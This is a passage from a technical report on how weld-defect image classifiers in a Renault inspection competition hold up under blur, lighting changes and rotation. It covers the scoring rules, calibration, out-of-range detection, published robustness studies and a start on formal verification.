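This was a clear improvement, but F1 gives a missed defect the same weight as a false alarm. The table shows the effect by applying the invented motion-blur sweep described earlier to 4,570 welds, 100 of them defective, and adding the average cost from the cost matrix.

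| Blur length | Defects missed | Precision | F1 | Average cost per weld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 4% | 42% | 0.58 | 4.4 |
| 5 pixels | 6% | 41% | 0.57 | 5.7 |
| 10 pixels | 19% | 48% | 0.60 | 13.9 |
| 15 pixels | 58% | 48% | 0.45 | 39.0 |
| 20 pixels | 82% | 29% | 0.22 | 54.6 |

As blur increases from 1 to 10 pixels, the number of missed defects rises from 4 to 19 and the average cost triples, but the F1 score rises because blur also removes false alarms. At 15 pixels, precision is still higher than at the start, but the average cost is almost twice the 20.5 per weld of sending every weld to the operator. In a test set with equal numbers of sound and defective welds, F1 would fall with each increase in blur. The protocol's term for its robustness set, "weld-balanced", could mean either that kind of balance or a balance between the three seams.

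F1 also handles abstention poorly. If only KO counts as detecting a defect, marking a defective weld UNKNOWN lowers F1 as much as marking it OK, although UNKNOWN costs 41 and OK costs 3,000. Under strong blur, a competitor could then raise the robustness score by guessing on welds where UNKNOWN has the lowest expected cost.

The organisers apply the cost matrix to altered photographs only in the drift test, where perturbations grow stronger over a sequence of images. Cost makes up half of that test's score, or 2.5% of the total.

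### What the average and the test ranges leave out

Averaging over severities can hide a failure at one of them. Suppose there are ten blur levels. One classifier has an F1 score of 0.86 at all of them, while another has 0.95 at nine and 0.05 at the tenth. Both average 0.86. The second classifier's failure at the tenth level lowers its total by only about 0.7 points out of 100, before the organisers rescale the parts of the score. Reporting the average cost at each severity would reveal the failure. Sending everything to the operator costs 20.5, so a classifier that costs more than that at some severity should not be giving verdicts there.

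The tested ranges also differ from those in which Renault needs the classifier to work, although the protocol describes the perturbations as staying within Renault's ranges.

| Perturbation | Required range | Tested range |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −10° to 10° | −30° to 30° |
| Shift | about 100 pixels | 0 to 20 pixels |
| Blur | variable, no figure | until the weld is no longer visible |
| Luminosity | 60 to 140 "lumens" | until the weld is no longer visible |

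If the rotation angles are evenly spaced, about two thirds of the rotation score comes from angles at which the classifier is required to answer UNKNOWN. A competitor who follows this requirement and abstains at 20 degrees may therefore score lower than one who ignores it.

The test is too easy for shifts. It moves the picture by the same number of pixels horizontally and vertically, up to 20, so it covers only one diagonal and about a fifth of the required distance. A classifier that fails when a car body stops 3 mm short could still get a perfect score. The 20-pixel limit applies to both image sizes, so the largest shift is about 1% of the width of a full-HD photograph and 2% of the width of a smaller one.

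Under blur and brightness changes, fine cracks disappear well before the weld does, so the curve probably includes severities at which no classifier could find them. Each such level added to the range would lower every classifier's score. The rankings might stay the same, but an area of 0.8 has no fixed meaning unless the numerical limits of the range are given.

### When blur makes a classifier confidently wrong

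The thresholds of 0.66% and 41% are useful only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. A classifier is calibrated if, among the welds to which it assigns a 1% probability of a defect, about one in a hundred is defective. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy.

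Chen and Zeng, in *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning*, tested two versions of the ResNet-18 network on the competition's photographs, one trained in the ordinary way and the other with extra weight on defective welds. Their test set had 4,452 sound and 100 defective welds.

| Result | Ordinary training | Extra weight on defects |
|---|---|---|
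| Defects found | 50% | 91% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| Average cost, more probable label | 33.9 | 7.5 |
| Average cost, answer with lowest expected cost | 9.4 | 9.2 |

The ordinary network has the smaller calibration error but misses half the defects. The error is low because it is averaged over welds that are almost all sound. If the network just gives the more probable label, using it costs more than having the operator check every weld.

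Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost greatly helped the ordinary network but made the other slightly worse. This suggests that the second network's probabilities were inaccurate, since with accurate ones the rule gives the lowest cost on average. Chen and Zeng also tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. It raised the cost by about 0.6 per weld, averaged over their eight test scenarios. They suggest that the sound welds, which outnumber the defective ones by about 45 to 1, largely determine the divisor.

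Conformal prediction gave lower costs. Engineers use separate calibration photographs to set a limit on how improbable a label may be before the classifier rules it out. If exactly one label remains, the classifier returns it, and otherwise it returns UNKNOWN. On the network with extra weight on defects, this reduced the average cost to 5.3, or 5.9 with a separate limit for each label. The method guarantees how often the true label is kept, but only if new photographs come from the same distribution as the calibration photographs, and a shaking conveyor breaks that condition. The separate limit for defects was also based on only about 25 defective welds.

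Blur can do more damage than these results suggest, because Chen and Zeng did not test increasing severities. A network may learn to recognise cracks by their sharp, dark edges, which blur removes. It may then give a blurred photograph a defect probability of 0.1%, so the calculated expected cost of an OK is 3.4. If the blur has erased every crack, the true probability is 2.2% and the expected cost is 66. The network's confidence does not fall as the picture gets worse, so a rule that abstains at low confidence does not flag the photograph.

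*AQuA* (Paul, Drolia and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this with an everyday photograph. A network labelled the photograph correctly, but after a barely noticeable motion blur it gave a wrong label with 41.6% confidence, which is high for a choice among 1,000 labels. Across a larger set of pictures, the network tolerated modest changes in brightness, but its accuracy fell steadily with even slight motion blur or loss of focus. The example shows that a confidence score can fail to warn of an error, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with welds.

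A severity sweep can give a better estimate of the risk. In the invented sweep, 0.43% of the welds marked OK are defective at 10 pixels of blur, and 1.3% are at 15 pixels. The limit is 0.66%, so the station should accept the classifier's OK answers at 10 pixels and send them to the operator at 15, regardless of the classifier's confidence. If 2.2% of all welds are defective, the risk reaches the limit when the classifier misses about 30% of defects. To apply this rule, the station has to measure the blur in each photograph, and the engineers have to repeat the calculation for brightness and for combinations of disturbances.

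The competition measures calibration only on unaltered photographs, so it would not detect this problem. The protocol's text weights calibration at 0.8 on defective welds and 0.2 on sound ones, but the formula for the combined score swaps these weights. With calibration errors of 0.40 on defective welds and 0.02 on sound ones, the combined error is 0.32 with the text's weights and 0.10 with the formula's.

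Calculating calibration separately for each true state also penalises justified uncertainty. Suppose a classifier assigns a 30% probability of a defect to each of 100 blurred photographs, and 30 of them do show defective welds. The classifier is perfectly calibrated on these photographs. But its more probable label is OK, with 70% confidence, and that label is wrong for all 30 defective welds, so the calibration error for defective welds is 0.70. A competitor could reduce this error by making the classifier more confident than the evidence justifies.

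### Detecting photographs outside the permitted range

Since a classifier's own confidence may not reveal a bad photograph, a station needs a separate check on its input. The simplest is a set of rules about image quality. Ingibergsson, Kraft and Schultz, in *Explicit Image Quality Detection Rules for Functional Safety in Computer Vision*, propose several for farm robots:

- the share of brightness levels that occur in the image, to detect wrong exposure;
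- the size of the largest area with values below 10 or above 245, to detect a covered lens or glare;
- the share of the image's energy that remains after a filter removes everything except fine detail, to detect blur;
- the amount of movement between successive images, to detect a camera that keeps sending the same picture.

An inspector can read such a rule and see exactly what it does, which is impossible with a neural network. Ingibergsson and colleagues tested the rules on 406 photographs that they had graded by hand. The fine-detail rule scored 0.999 out of 1 at separating photographs with no visible structure from all the others. Guessing would have scored about 0.93, because that was the share of good photographs. The rule scored 0.50 at separating perfectly sharp photographs from slightly soft ones, compared with about 0.35 for guessing. Such rules can therefore catch a covered lens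 or a failed lamp, but they may not detect the moderate blur at which cracks begin to disappear.

Programs that predict how good a picture looks to people are no better suited to the task. Paul and colleagues compared one such program's ratings with a network's confidence in the correct label and found a correlation of only 0.1 under motion blur. They instead trained a small network to predict how much a distortion would disturb several classifiers. Using it to discard bad frames reduced false matches in face recognition by 17%, about three times the reduction from the older program.

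The competition relies on an out-of-distribution score, which classifiers can return to indicate how far an image lies outside the permitted range. A program might calculate it from the distance between the network's internal values for a new photograph and those for the training photographs. By convention, a score of 1 or more marks the image as outside the range. According to the *FAQ*, the classifier should then answer UNKNOWN with a probability of 1.

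The organisers evaluate these scores by AUROC, here the chance that an unusable photograph gets a higher score than a normal one. They calculate it for photographs that were bad when taken, with a weight of 0.7, and for artificially damaged ones, with a weight of 0.3. The artificial damage also includes colour faults, noise and dead pixels. Giving real faults more weight is sensible, because a program can learn to recognise the traces of a particular artificial blur.

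AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a classifier gives every normal photograph a score of 0.01 and every unusable one 0.02, its AUROC is 100%, but with a threshold of 1 it would never send a photograph to the operator. The *FAQ* confirms that the evaluation does not really use the threshold. The organisers also chose clearly visible welds as normal images and severely obscured ones as unusable, so a high AUROC is weak evidence of how well a classifier handles the doubtful photographs in between. The test also does not cover excessive rotation, because the criterion for this part of the score is visibility, and a weld turned by 20 degrees is perfectly visible even though it is outside the required range.

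Sending photographs to the operator can also remove most of the benefit of automation. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system for surface defects that decides only when its confidence is high. It classified 33 images (12.2% of the total) by itself, all correctly. Both of its errors were among the images it sent for review, so people had to check about 237 images to catch them. Thirty-three correct answers are also weak evidence, since the 95% confidence interval for accuracy starts at 89.4%. To show that fewer than 0.66% of OK answers are wrong, a factory would need about 450 consecutive correct ones.

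### The results of the competition

The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) reports that the total score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions. CEA-List's *Awards and distinctions* (2025) says that the institute, which also developed AIMOS, came third. The organisers do not appear to have published a full ranking with a separate robustness score for each classifier.

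The organisers rescaled the parts of the score so that a classifier that always answers UNKNOWN gets about 10, and one with 2.5% to 5% classification errors and 5% errors in detecting out-of-range images gets about 90. A total of 85 therefore does not mean 85% accuracy. The score also depends on the kind of error. The organisers report a very low score for always answering OK, although this produces only 2.2% errors on this data.

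A high score on one part can also make up for a low score on another. A classifier with a robustness score of 40 and perfect scores elsewhere would total 85, so we can't tell from the total whether the winning classifiers are very robust.

Some of the rise from 30 to 85 may come from the change of formula. The switch to F1, the new weights and the rescaling all came on 13 June, two months into the main phase, so scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable. IRT SystemX's *Terms & Conditions* allowed changes to the score based on competitors' feedback until the main phase began on 14 April, though a general clause also let the organisers modify the rules.

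Competitors could also submit up to five times a day and see their score each time. The standard test has about 100 defective welds, so repeated small adjustments can raise a score by fitting those particular welds. Under the rules, each competitor's last submission gets a final evaluation, but not necessarily on new photographs. A factory considering one of these classifiers should therefore retest it on welds that were not used in the competition and count the missed defects at each severity.

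## How much accuracy inspection classifiers lose

The Renault competition has no public robustness score for each classifier, so measured losses have to come from published studies of other factory images, including steel sheet, signal lights and a range of small products. These studies differ so much in task, severity of the image changes and share of defective parts that a ten-point loss in one can be a better result than a two-point loss in another.

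### Steel defects under blur, brightness changes and noise

*RobustDefect-LLM* tests a classifier that identifies the type of defect on a steel surface, such as a scratch, a pit or a net of fine cracks. The classifier is MobileNetV3-Large, a small network that runs quickly on ordinary computers. It was trained on 1,259 greyscale photographs from NEU-DET, a widely used public set with six types of defect, and tested on another 270.

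The test photographs were then altered at three intensities. Each photograph had a 70% chance of receiving each of these changes: Gaussian blur, a random gain in brightness, and noise (a random change to every pixel).

| Intensity | Blur (σ) | Gain | Noise (standard deviation) | Right answers out of 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none | 268 (99.3%) |
| 0.3 | 0.6 pixels | 0.88 to 1.12 | 15 grey levels | 237 (87.8%) |
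| 0.6 | 1.2 pixels | 0.76 to 1.24 | 31 grey levels | 104 (38.5%) |
| 0.9 | 1.8 pixels | 0.64 to 1.36 | 46 grey levels | 91 (33.7%) |

Guessing would get about 45 right. Most of the loss occurs between intensities 0.3 and 0.6, where accuracy falls by 49 points, so testing at finer steps in that range would be more useful than the test at 0.9.

The published totals do not show which disturbance reduced accuracy, but noise and blur are both plausible causes. At the highest intensity, about 81 photographs had no noise and the classifier got 91 right, as would happen if it recognised those 81 and failed on nearly all the others. About as many photographs had no blur, so blur would explain the result equally well. The developers had trained the network with brightness changes of up to 10% and small rotations, but with neither blur nor noise. They could narrow down the cause without running a new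 test by sorting their results according to which disturbances each photograph received. At each intensity, about 57 photographs should have blur but no noise, and about 57 should have noise but no blur.

The errors were also spread unevenly across the defect types. At intensity 0.6, precision averaged 73.5% over the six types, but recall, the share of each type that the network found, averaged only 38.5%. This pattern arises when a network assigns most degraded photographs to a few classes and seldom uses the others. NEU-DET contains no photographs of sound steel, so the test measures how often the network confuses one defect with another, not how often it misses defects. A weld classifier that labelled most strongly degraded photographs OK would let most defects through, while one that labelled them KO would leave the operator to check nearly every weld.

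### Small multimodal models under motion blur and low light

A multimodal language model answers questions about a photograph in words, so a factory could use one to describe a defect as well as detect it. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models small enough to run on a factory's own computers, along with a few larger ones for comparison. None had special training for the task. The test used 410 photographs of 20 kinds of object, including cables, screws and circuit boards. It had 4,510 multiple-choice questions with five options each.

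Arunan and colleagues applied a 12-pixel motion blur to a random half of the photographs, darkened the other half with a gain of 0.6 and an offset of −10, and asked the same questions again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after these changes.

| Model | All questions | Defects, one photograph | Defects, with a sound part for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.0 | 76.7 → 75.9 | 76.2 → 75.7 | 73.7 → 72.1 |
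| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.3 → 86.1 | 76.6 → 72.9 | 84.9 → 81.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.2 → 83.2 | 79.2 → 75.9 | 77.0 → 70.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.3 → 79.6 | 74.2 → 69.5 | 79.6 → 73.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.8 → 93.0 | 86.1 → 85.6 | 86.8 → 86.3 |

Over all questions, the six small models lost between 0.8 and 2.4 points. These averages understate the effect on inspection, because many of the questions are about what an object is or what colour it is, which blur rarely hides. On questions about defects, some models lost up to seven points. Larger models were not consistently more robust. The three mid-sized open models, with 6 to 8 billion parameters, each lost more than any of the six small ones, which have at most 4 billion.

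These losses are much smaller than those on steel, but the comparison favors the language models. Their tests used only one severity and no noise. Their accuracy also had less room to fall, since most of them already got about a quarter or more of the defect questions wrong on clean photographs. And many of the defects, such as a missing wire or a broken tooth on a zip, are too large for a 12-pixel streak to hide.

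The published figures combine blur with low light, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost to each. The darkening is also slightly unrealistic because the software function takes absolute values where a camera would clip. As a result, a pure black pixel ends up at 10 while a slightly lighter one ends up at 0. This could matter for a crack in deep shadow, though probably not for most of these objects.

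### Signal lights, and how to compare one blur with another

An older study measured the effects of blur and brightness separately. Nilsson and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to read the coloured lights that show whether a factory machine is running, idle or faulty. It chose among ten labels and was right on more than 99% of unaltered images. This was an easy test, because the training and test images came from the same 95 minutes of video of five machines.

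| Change to the largest images (20 × 45 pixels) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | over 99% |
| Gamma 0.5 or 1.5 | close to 99% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1.5 | about 84% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 3 | about 52% |

Motion blur had a similar effect to Gaussian blur. Shrinking the images to 7 × 13 pixels lowered accuracy by only about two points on its own. But blur lowered accuracy more on small images than on large ones, and the worst combinations of blur and small size reduced it to about 15%.

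The signal-light and steel studies both include a Gaussian blur with a σ between 1 and 2 pixels, but the blur is much larger relative to image width in the signal-light study. There, a σ of 1.5 pixels is 7.5% of the width. The NEU-DET steel photographs are 200 pixels wide, so even the strongest blur was below 1% of the width. The steel classifier still did far worse.

Blur is better measured against the size of the detail that the classifier needs. Each lamp in a three-colour signal light is at most about 15 pixels high, ten times the moderate blur's σ of 1.5 pixels, and its colour fills most of that area. A hairline crack may be 2 pixels wide, and the same blur removes half its contrast. A weld classifier that has to find such cracks can therefore be expected to lose more accuracy from that blur than the signal-light classifier did, even though the blur is invisible at the scale of the whole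 photograph.

The network's input size matters too. Many classifiers shrink every photograph to 224 pixels across. For a full-HD original, this reduces a 10-pixel blur streak to about one pixel, but it also reduces a 2-pixel crack to about a quarter of a pixel, so the crack almost vanishes even without blur. Such a classifier's accuracy could stay flat in a blur test because resizing had already nearly erased the cracks.

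The datasets also differ in their share of defective parts, which makes results harder to compare. All the steel photographs show defects, and probably about three quarters of those in *RobustMAD* do, compared with 2.2% in the Renault competition. Overall accuracy in the steel study or *RobustMAD* is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on a production line, where most parts are sound.

### Whether blur costs more than brightness

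Moderate blur usually lowers accuracy more than a moderate change in brightness. In the signal-light study, moderate blur lowered accuracy by about 15 points, while a moderate gamma change barely affected it. Paul and colleagues also found that blur was more harmful on everyday photographs. This is probably because blur removes fine detail from the start, while a uniform change in brightness preserves the pattern of light and dark until pixels clip or the darkest shades merge. A network trained on images with some variation in brightness can also adjust for such a change.

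However, the researchers chose which levels to call "moderate", and a gamma of 1.5 is not necessarily as severe as a blur with a σ of 1.5. At a gamma of 0.25 or 2.5, the accuracy of the signal-light classifier fell very quickly even for the largest images. A gamma of 2.5 turns a mid-grey of 128 into 46, so dim colours become nearly black. Severe darkening probably reduced its accuracy more than moderate blur did. The plant disease classifier in *AgroVisNet* lost most of its accuracy under strong brightening, which is further evidence that changes in brightness are not always harmless.

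Changes in brightness should also reduce accuracy more than blur when defects are large. A 10-pixel motion blur barely changes a hole 60 pixels across, but the hole can disappear if the metal around it is so dark that both are clipped to black. Changes in the light's direction can do more harm than blur too, since they can add false edges. Brightness may therefore be the greater concern for an engineer who expects large holes and has an ageing lamp. Blur is the better first test when looking for hairline cracks on a shaking line.

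### Photographs taken under changed lighting

All the losses reported so far come from simulated changes to images. The best-known set of industrial photographs with real changes in lighting is MVTec AD 2. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues introduced it in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025) because detectors had nearly reached the maximum score on its predecessor. The new set has more than 8,000 photographs in eight scenarios, including transparent objects and extremely small defects.

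MVTec AD 2 tests anomaly detectors, which learn only from images of defect-free parts, so its results do not transfer directly to a classifier trained on defects as well. MVTec, the company that publishes the dataset, warns that the training images may not include the lighting conditions in the test images. *SuperAD* (2025) lists at least four conditions for each scene: regular light, too little light, too much light, and additional light sources.

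One part of the set shows the same scenes as another part, photographed again under varied lighting, according to MVTec. The objects and their defects are therefore identical, so comparing the two isolates the effect of lighting. *SuperAD* reports that the score of a detector called MSFlow drops by 51.1% from the regular photographs to the varied ones.

The score, AU-PRO, measures how well a detector marks defective areas. It averages the share of each defective area that the detector marks, and repeats this at looser thresholds until the detector wrongly marks 5% of the defect-free pixels. Heckler-Kram and colleagues found that even leading methods averaged less than 60%, so MSFlow's 51.1% loss is probably relative, meaning it lost about half of its original score.

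Other detectors can be far less sensitive. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports results by lighting condition for INP-Former, a newer detector that compares each part of an image with a small number of "prototypes" of what is normal. The study covers versions with one prototype and with six. The table shows the change from regular lighting in percentage points. AUROC measures how well the detector separates defective images from sound ones.

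| Condition | AUROC, one prototype | AUROC, six | AU-PRO, one prototype | AU-PRO, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | +0.7 | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| "Shift 1" | −5.1 | −1.7 | −4.3 | −9.3 |

Overexposure had almost no effect on the detector's scores. "Shift 1", which presumably involves additional or different light sources, lowered them by several points. The version with six prototypes was better at deciding whether a part was defective but lost more of its ability to show where, so the better version depends on the task. The results come from one training run, with only 4 to 12 images of defect-free parts for each object and condition, so differences of a point or two mean little. The same condition name can also refer to different lighting changes for different objects.

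A larger reason for caution about the reassuring row is that the study calculates each score within one lighting condition, and both scores depend only on how the parts rank. Suppose sound parts get anomaly scores of 0.1 to 0.3 under regular light, defective parts get 0.4 to 0.6, and the factory sets its alarm at 0.35. If a brighter lamp adds 0.3 to every anomaly score, AUROC remains 100%, but every sound part now sets off the alarm. A factory needs to know how many false alarms and missed defects occur at the threshold it uses, before and after the change.

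This may also explain part of the contrast with MSFlow. Its result on the varied photographs probably pools all the lighting conditions under a single threshold. This lowers the result for a detector whose anomaly scores shift with the light, even if it ranks parts well within each lighting condition.

### Simulated drift against photographed drift

*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) tests eight anomaly detectors on both simulated and photographed drift. It simulates drift by altering photographs from several industrial sets. The photographed drift comes from AeBAD, a set of pictures of aircraft-engine blades taken with different backgrounds, lighting and camera angles. The table gives the AUROC of five of the detectors before and after the drift.

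| Detector | Simulated drift | Photographed drift |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 → 74.4 | 71.9 → 70.3 |
| MMR | 91.2 → 65.2 | 84.8 → 81.8 |
| Reverse distillation | 90.7 → 48.6 | 80.7 → 77.0 |
| MSFlow | 87.9 → 53.6 | 62.2 → 50.7 |
| GLASS | 86.3 → 55.9 | 72.7 → 55.6 |

Simulated drift lowered the eight detectors' scores by an average of 28 points, and photographed drift lowered them by about 7. Lower starting scores can't fully explain the difference, although a detector that starts at 72% has less room to fall because guessing gives 50%. PatchCore was about equally good at marking defective areas in both sets of original photographs, with scores of 84.5 and 83.2. Simulated drift lowered its score to 29.9, while photographed drift lowered it only to 82.1.

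The simulated changes were probably more severe than those the camera captured. According to its supplement, *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* applied one or two changes to each altered photograph, chosen at random from different categories. The changes include Gaussian blur with a σ of up to 1.5 pixels, brightness factors from 0.5 to 1.5, noise, and up to three layers of shadow with a brightness factor of 0, which presumably means solid black, darker than most factory shadows. The two tests also used different objects, so some of the gap may arise because the blades are easier to recognise under changed conditions.

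For a factory choosing between detectors, their ranking by loss matters more than the average loss. Reverse distillation had the largest loss under simulated drift but the third smallest under photographed drift, where GLASS had the largest. The correlation between the eight detectors' rankings in the two tests is about 0.4, which is weak and could easily be chance with so few detectors. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* found a strong correlation for road scenes, but these tests do not show one.

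In the same table, PatchCore reaches only 71.9% on AeBAD before any drift. Its 28-point drop from MVTec AD to AeBAD-S therefore probably comes mostly from harder objects and defects, and little of it from the changed conditions.

Photographs from real production can still be harder than either test. *ISP-AD*, which presents images of screen-printed products with defects from the factory floor, argues that most public datasets use near-ideal imaging conditions, which makes detectors look more useful than they are. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) provides photographs of objects from several angles under ten programmed lighting conditions, and deliberately keeps dark regions, glare and sensor noise. An engineer could use such photographs to test the effects of lighting without simulating them.

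### Rotation

Few studies measure how much accuracy classifiers lose when factory parts are rotated, and the standard benchmarks offer little help. Schönfeld (2025) notes in *Tailored Transformation Invariance for Industrial Anomaly Detection* that most images in current benchmarks show only minor shifts, because a part that fills the frame can't move far without leaving it. Rotations can be larger, because some objects, such as loose screws, can normally lie at any angle. A detector trained on such images has to cope with every orientation. A weld on a car body has one expected angle, so a high score on screws doesn't show how accurate a weld classifier is when the weld is rotated 10 degrees.

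Some developers build tolerance of rotation into the program. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *UniSpector*, do this for a system that finds defects resembling a sample picture. It applies a Fourier transform, which describes an image patch as a sum of striped patterns with different spacings and directions. For each spacing ρ, it then averages the strength of the stripes over all directions:

h(ρ) = mean of |F(u, v)| over all (u, v) at distance ρ from the centre

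F(u, v) is the Fourier transform of the patch. Turning the patch turns the stripes but doesn't change their spacing, so h(ρ) stays nearly the same. It changes slightly because the patch is a rectangle drawn around the defect, and a slanted crack needs a differently shaped rectangle from an upright one. Averaging also loses information about direction, so a scratch across the brushing marks on metal and a scratch along them can give similar values, although only the first would be easy to see. Kim and colleagues therefore combine h(ρ) with ordinary image features that keep the direction.

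Adding this component raised the system's score for finding defects from 24.0 to 43.0 out of 100 on a large set of industrial objects. The component also supplies information about fine texture, and the experiment did not test the two functions separately, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from handling rotation. Robustness to rotation also does not ensure robustness to other changes. The full system scored 69.1 on new defect types from that set but only 14.1 to 32.8 on three sets it had not trained on. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in illumination, texture and image capture, though the products and defects were also new.

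The best measurements of the effect of rotation are still those of Engstrom and colleagues, who used everyday pictures. Their networks classified whole objects, which are much larger than a crack, so it would be risky to assume that weld classifiers do better.

### Training on altered images

The obvious remedy is to add blurred, darkened and rotated copies of images to the training set. Nilsson and colleagues expected this to help with signal lights but left it for later work. *RobustDefect-LLM* trained its steel classifier on copies with slight brightness changes and small rotations, but its accuracy still collapsed when blur and noise were added. This suggests that learning to tolerate one disturbance does not make a classifier tolerate others. The evidence would be stronger if the paper had also tested a network trained without altered copies, to show how much worse it performed.

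Outside the factory, the measured gains vary widely. In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, training on rotated pictures helped greatly on one collection but hardly at all on another, where it also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. In tests by Müller and colleagues, training on lens aberrations helped least against the blur left out of training. Like the steel result, these findings suggest that a factory should expect the largest gain on the exact perturbations it trains on, a smaller gain on related ones, and perhaps none on others.

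This makes test results easy to misread. If the same blurring program produces both the training copies and the test copies, a high score may only show that the network has learned that program's blur. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) cites RobustAD, a 2025 benchmark of real changes in image capture, for this warning and for a second one, that robustness to simulated changes may not carry over to real ones. In response, the paper also reports results for a version of its detector trained without the alterations that overlap with the test. A weld inspection team could similarly train with Gaussian blur, then test with motion blur and with photographs taken through a lens deliberately put out of focus.

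Mezher and Marble (2023), in *A Novel Strategy for Improving Robustness in Computer Vision Manufacturing Defect Detection*, argue that altered copies of training photographs can contain only the variation already in those photographs plus whatever the engineer thought to add, while production may change in some other way. To keep networks from learning shortcuts, they instead trained on one type of defect across many materials and backgrounds, so that the defect was the only thing the pictures had in common. Networks that also had to draw a box around the defect coped better with new backgrounds than networks that only gave a label. This is good evidence about unfamiliar backgrounds, but it doesn't show whether the approach helps with a faint crack under blur, where there is little left to draw a box around.

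Another option is to adapt the detector to the changed images. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025) reports that PatchCore's performance on MVTec AD drops by 18.58% under Gaussian noise. It also reports that its own method, RoDA, recovers much of such losses by aligning the features of the new images with those from training. Two earlier adaptation methods that work well for ordinary classification did poorly at finding anomalies. Part of the difficulty is that defects also differ from the training images, so a program that adapts too readily could learn to treat a run of defective parts as normal.

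### Controlling the light and shortening the exposure

A factory can also prevent the disturbance by keeping its lighting constant. The paired photographs in MVTec AD 2 show the benefit, which equals the loss from changing the light. MSFlow scores roughly twice as high under regular lighting as under varied lighting. INP-Former scores a few points higher under regular lighting than under one changed condition, but no higher than under overexposure. Keeping the lighting constant requires no retraining and does not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs.

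If the INP-Former results hold up, they suggest that stray light and light from a new direction deserve more attention than a moderate rise in brightness, so a cover that keeps out daylight could be a better purchase than a lamp with perfectly stable output. Wu, Gao and Xu (2019) were more optimistic about leaving the light alone, claiming in *Uneven illumination surface defects inspection based on convolutional neural network* that a network could correctly identify defects on copper strip and steel under uneven light without preprocessing the images. But tolerating kinds of uneven light found in the training photographs is easier than tolerating a kind that appears only after installation, which is the case that MVTec AD 2 tests.

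The equivalent remedy for blur is a shorter exposure. Published measurements of how this affects an inspection classifier are hard to find, so an estimate has to combine different sources. In the earlier example, a tenfold cut in exposure almost removed the streak but raised the noise in a well-lit pixel to about 3.2% of its value. The mildest noise in the steel test was about twice as much, at 6% of the full range, and the steel classifier still got 87.8% right with blur and brightness changes added. By that comparison, a shorter exposure looks worthwhile for cracks that run across the motion.

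Shortening the exposure reduces blur but adds noise, which is a worse trade for defects with little contrast. PatchCore's loss under noise shows that a detector can be sensitive to it, and the faint crack in the earlier example barely stood out from the noise after the exposure was shortened. For cracks that run along the direction of motion, a shorter exposure adds noise without making them easier to detect. A bright enough flash allows a short exposure without the added noise. An engineer can check whether the flash is worth its price by photographing the same defective welds on the moving line at both exposures, with and without the flash, and counting how many the classifier misses each time.

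## Proving that a prediction cannot change

Steady lamps and short exposures reduce the variation in a factory's photographs but do not remove it. A severity sweep tests only a few levels of the remaining variation, so a classifier that is right at rotations of 4 and 5 degrees may still be wrong at 4.5. Formal verification can prove mathematically that no perturbation in a stated set, such as all rotations from 4 to 5 degrees, changes the classifier's answer.

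Testing can sometimes prove that a prediction cannot change. If pixel values and brightness offsets are whole numbers, a photograph has only 121 copies with offsets from −60 to 60, and an engineer can test them all. But a rotation angle can take any value, and combining perturbations multiplies the number of copies. In *TSS*, a paper on guarantees for transformed images, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) consider exhaustive search infeasible in general for this reason.

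### A worked example with three pixels

For a very simple classifier, a few lines of arithmetic give the proof. Suppose it looks at three neighbouring pixels across a possible crack and computes the score

s = x₁ − 1.8x₂ + x₃ − 120

The classifier outputs KO (defective) if s is positive and OK (sound) otherwise. A crack of value 150 in metal of value 200 gives s = 10, so the output is KO. Sound metal gives s = −80, so the output is OK.

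A brightness offset b adds b to every pixel, so it changes the score by b times the sum of the weights. The weights are 1, −1.8 and 1, and their sum is 0.2. For the cracked metal this gives

s(b) = 10 + 0.2b

The answer stays KO as long as the offset b is above −50. In general, a linear classifier with score s and weights that sum to W can change its answer only at b = −s/W. If W is zero, no offset changes the answer.

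Clipping adds an upper limit to the safe interval. At an offset b of 55, the metal reaches 255 and stops getting brighter, but the crack does not. Above that offset the score is 120 − 1.8b, which falls to zero at about 66.7. The exact safe interval therefore runs from −50 to about 66.7. A sweep in steps of 20 would find correct answers from −40 to 60 and errors at −60 and 80, but it would not find the exact limits.

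### Why a box around every pixel is too large

In much of the research on verification, every pixel may vary independently by up to some amount ε. The permitted images then form a box with one dimension for each pixel. A brightness change moves all pixels together, so the images it can produce form only a line through that box.

In the three-pixel example, the worst change in the box darkens the metal and brightens the crack, which lowers the score by (1 + 1.8 + 1)ε, or 3.8ε. The prediction is therefore guaranteed only for ε below about 2.6 grey levels, although it would stay the same under a uniform darkening of almost 50. A proof for the box also covers every brightness offset of the same size, but the proof may fail because of an image that no change in lighting could produce.

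An engineer can avoid the box by adding a layer in front of the network. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, fix the original photograph x′ and leave only the offset b free:

xᵢ = x′ᵢ + b

For contrast, they scale each pixel's distance from a mean value μ by a factor c:

xᵢ = μ + c(x′ᵢ − μ)

With μ set to zero, the verification program has to consider only one unknown number in each case, instead of one for every pixel.

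### Following a range of images through a network

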